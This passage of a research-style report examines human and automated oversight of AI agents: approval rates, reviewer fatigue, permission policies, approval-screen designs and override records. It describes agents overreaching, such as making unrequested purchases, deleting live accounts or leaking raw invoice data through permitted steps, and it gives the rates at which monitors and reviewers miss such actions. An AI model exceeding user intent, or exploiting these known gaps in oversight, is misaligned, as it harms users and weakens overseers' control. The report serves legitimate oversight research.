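These are a few cases from one team, with no count of how often such checks worked. The team also examined the agents' finished work, so the leg plot's value for stopping a running agent is an extrapolation.

### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had earlier reported 93%. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they don't approve everything by reflex, though a user may reject a plan just to change a detail.

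A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, any more than a high override rate does in a hospital, because most commands are probably harmless. To test whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic changed the text of one request to show a clearly dangerous command to 1,053 paid testers. Approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the difference, but the testers who got through that many requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

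Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it would have let through, so having them review what the check allowed would have added very little. But they were working in a test environment and had less to lose than a developer whose own files are at risk. Anthropic also published these figures to explain why it was replacing most requests with the automated check, which became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. In an earlier evaluation, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

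### Attention as a limited resource

If people tire, asking them about more actions could make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this with a simulation rather than an experiment on people. A guard program scores 125 actions by a coding agent and escalates the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes for a set number of requests, called its capacity. Each request after that lowers its chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reaches that minimum at the 65th request.

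| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, escalating everything is never the safest policy, because requests about harmless actions tire the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrive. As Turan says, this follows directly from the assumption about fatigue. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, so the model doesn't show how much a break or a second reviewer would help. In practice, an unnecessary request may reduce safety as well as waste time, but a company can't use the model to work out how many requests a real person can handle.

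*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a short experiment in which fewer requests brought no clear gain in safety. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the user's instructions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

| Who decided | Requests per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Total time |
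|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18.0 | 60% | 142 s |
| A model first, then the person | 10.0 | 54% | 120 s |
| The person's own standing rules | 10.9 | 40% | 129 s |

The model sent all seven overreaching actions to the person and allowed eight others. People in the last group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133.

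Eighteen actions are too few to produce the fatigue in Turan's model, so the experiment doesn't count against the model. Yan also recruited some of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment. That group did worse than the model-first group, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Some of the "overreach" is also debatable. For example, many travelers would welcome a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nearly everyone approved.

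### One flag in three forms

Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicate test accounts from its customer database. The agent prepares to delete 412 accounts, and a monitor flags the action. The simplest screen would show the reviewer only a number.

> Risk score: 0.82

When a screen shows only a monitor's risk score, reviewers may judge it by their own idea of what counts as high. Many would read a score of 82 as an 82% chance of harm, although a risk score need not be a probability. Reviewers also have nothing to check, so those who trust the monitor will refuse the action and those who have seen many false alarms will approve it.

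Adding an advisory label changes little.

> Risk score: 0.82 (advisory only, please verify)

The reviewer now has an instruction to verify the flag but still has nothing to verify it with, so they can only take the score a little less seriously. Since the score is a warning, that makes them more likely to approve the deletion. An "advisory" label can therefore make reviewers less cautious when it is attached to a monitor's alarm, even though it encourages caution on a chatbot's answer.

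A more useful screen would start with the action and the evidence.

Suppose a reviewer tells an AI agent to "Remove the duplicate test accounts," and the agent requests approval to permanently delete 412 accounts from the live customer database. The approval screen shows the proposed action beside the reviewer's instruction. It also shows that 37 of the accounts placed an order in the past 90 days, links to those accounts, and gives the age of the last backup, which is six days. Below this is a flag for possible deletion of real data, with a note that 46 of the last 200 flags of this type (23%) proved right when staff investigated. The on-screen guidance is to open the 37 accounts, then refuse the request and ask for a corrected list if any belongs to a real customer. A reviewer who can't tell should send the request to the database owner.

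With this version, the reviewer can check 37 particular accounts, which could settle the matter in a few minutes. The flag's precision comes after the evidence because a busy reviewer who saw only the 23% might approve. As in a security operations center, each flag can deserve a look even when most are false, if missing a real one would do enough damage. The 23% is reliable only if staff investigated all 200 flags or a random sample of them, because investigating only the suspicious ones would make the figure too high.

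The longer screen takes more time to read, and someone has to build a system that can find those 37 accounts. If the agent supplied the evidence itself, the screen could mislead the reviewer just as the green check marks may have done.

### Evidence before the verdict

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of such a screen. In one of its examples, a user lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

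Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions about requests like this, half of them unsafe. They used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
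| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

The last screen showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and linked to the steps that proved it, but left the reviewer to decide whether this broke the user's rule. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Organizing those facts may also have helped, but the adjusted gain over the plain log was 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from a 3.8-point loss to a 19.7-point gain.

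Showing evidence has been tested directly on agent oversight, with encouraging results. None of the four screens displayed a verdict, so the effect of withholding one is still untested there. The support for withholding it comes from the fact-checking raters, who over-relied on the AI when they saw its reasoning and verdict but not when they saw only its evidence.

Showing reviewers the evidence takes time and blocks some legitimate work. If one request in 100 is unsafe and the rates in the table hold, replacing the short description with the last screen for 1,000 requests would stop about three more unsafe actions, block about 58 more legitimate ones and add nearly five hours of reading. This could be worthwhile for payments or deletions but hardly for every command. Reviewers would also miss any consequence that the software failed to find. In a separate test without reviewers, Hossain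 and colleagues' monitor detected 89% of 120 violations.

### A first judgment before the flag

Reviewers could also decide before they see the flag. This idea comes from research on other kinds of advice, where the evidence for it is weak. Showing the AI's answer after people had given their own made no clear difference to final accuracy on skin images. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues mention cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept an AI's answer, only as future work.

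If the system asks for a first judgment only on flagged actions, the reviewer can tell from the request that the action was flagged. The system would have to ask about some unflagged actions too. With 10 flagged and 30 unflagged actions a day, at 33 seconds each, the reviewer would spend 22 minutes a day instead of five and a half. The agent would also have to wait for the reviewer. Some warnings might fail because a reviewer who has already approved an action is reluctant to reverse the decision.

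The organization could measure the flags' effect by counting how often they led reviewers to correct a wrong first judgment and how often they led reviewers to abandon a correct one.

### A few tiers, each with its own action

Anthropic's coding agent sorts actions into three tiers. In automatic mode, it can read and search files without review. It can also edit files inside the project, because the user can inspect and reverse those changes. Other actions, such as commands and web requests, go to an automated check. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the system prompts the user.

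Each tier leads to a different outcome, whereas a label such as "medium risk" leaves the reviewer to work out what to do. But Anthropic has published error rates for the check and no comparison of the tiers with a system that has none. Severity tiers in hospitals were associated with higher acceptance of alerts, although the most severe alerts also came with hard stops. Yan's experiment suggests caution about letting users assign the tiers, because most people put nearly everything under "ask".

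Tiered review saves time by leaving actions in the lowest tiers unreviewed, so harmful ones can go through. Anthropic's system, for example, would not warn the user about a harmful edit inside the project, and the user would have to spot it afterward.

### Test cases and records of overrides

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. Anthropic's test with paid testers shows that this method can measure oversight, but it is unknown whether regular test cases would make overseers better at it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three programs had done. Everyone got this feedback, so the improvement may have come from practice rather than the feedback.

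Any extra alertness may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, but if the pattern is real, an occasional test case would do little to keep reviewers alert for the rest of the week.

Frequent test cases take time from real work, but a few show little about any one reviewer. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 test cases could have a true detection rate from about 46% to 88%. Reviewers who expect test cases may also start refusing legitimate actions to be safe.

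The same paper proposes tracking how often reviewers accept or override the system. No experiment described here tested whether such records improve the oversight of agents. As with hospital alerts, the override rate can't show who was right. Harm may eventually come to light if a reviewer overrules a flag and approves the action, but if the reviewer refuses, nobody learns whether the action would have been harmless. Someone with the right skills would need to spend time investigating a sample of both kinds of decision.

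Keeping records can also discourage reviewers from using their own judgment. Radiologists in the keep-or-delete experiment made slightly more errors on X-rays with wrong AI results when they believed those results would stay on file. An agent's overseer might likewise hesitate to overrule a monitor if the log will show it, and so might refuse more harmless actions. Passi and Singh warn that overseers can become "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. A fairer record would include exactly what the screen displayed and how long the reviewer had, so an investigator could tell whether the reviewer had a real chance of catching the problem.
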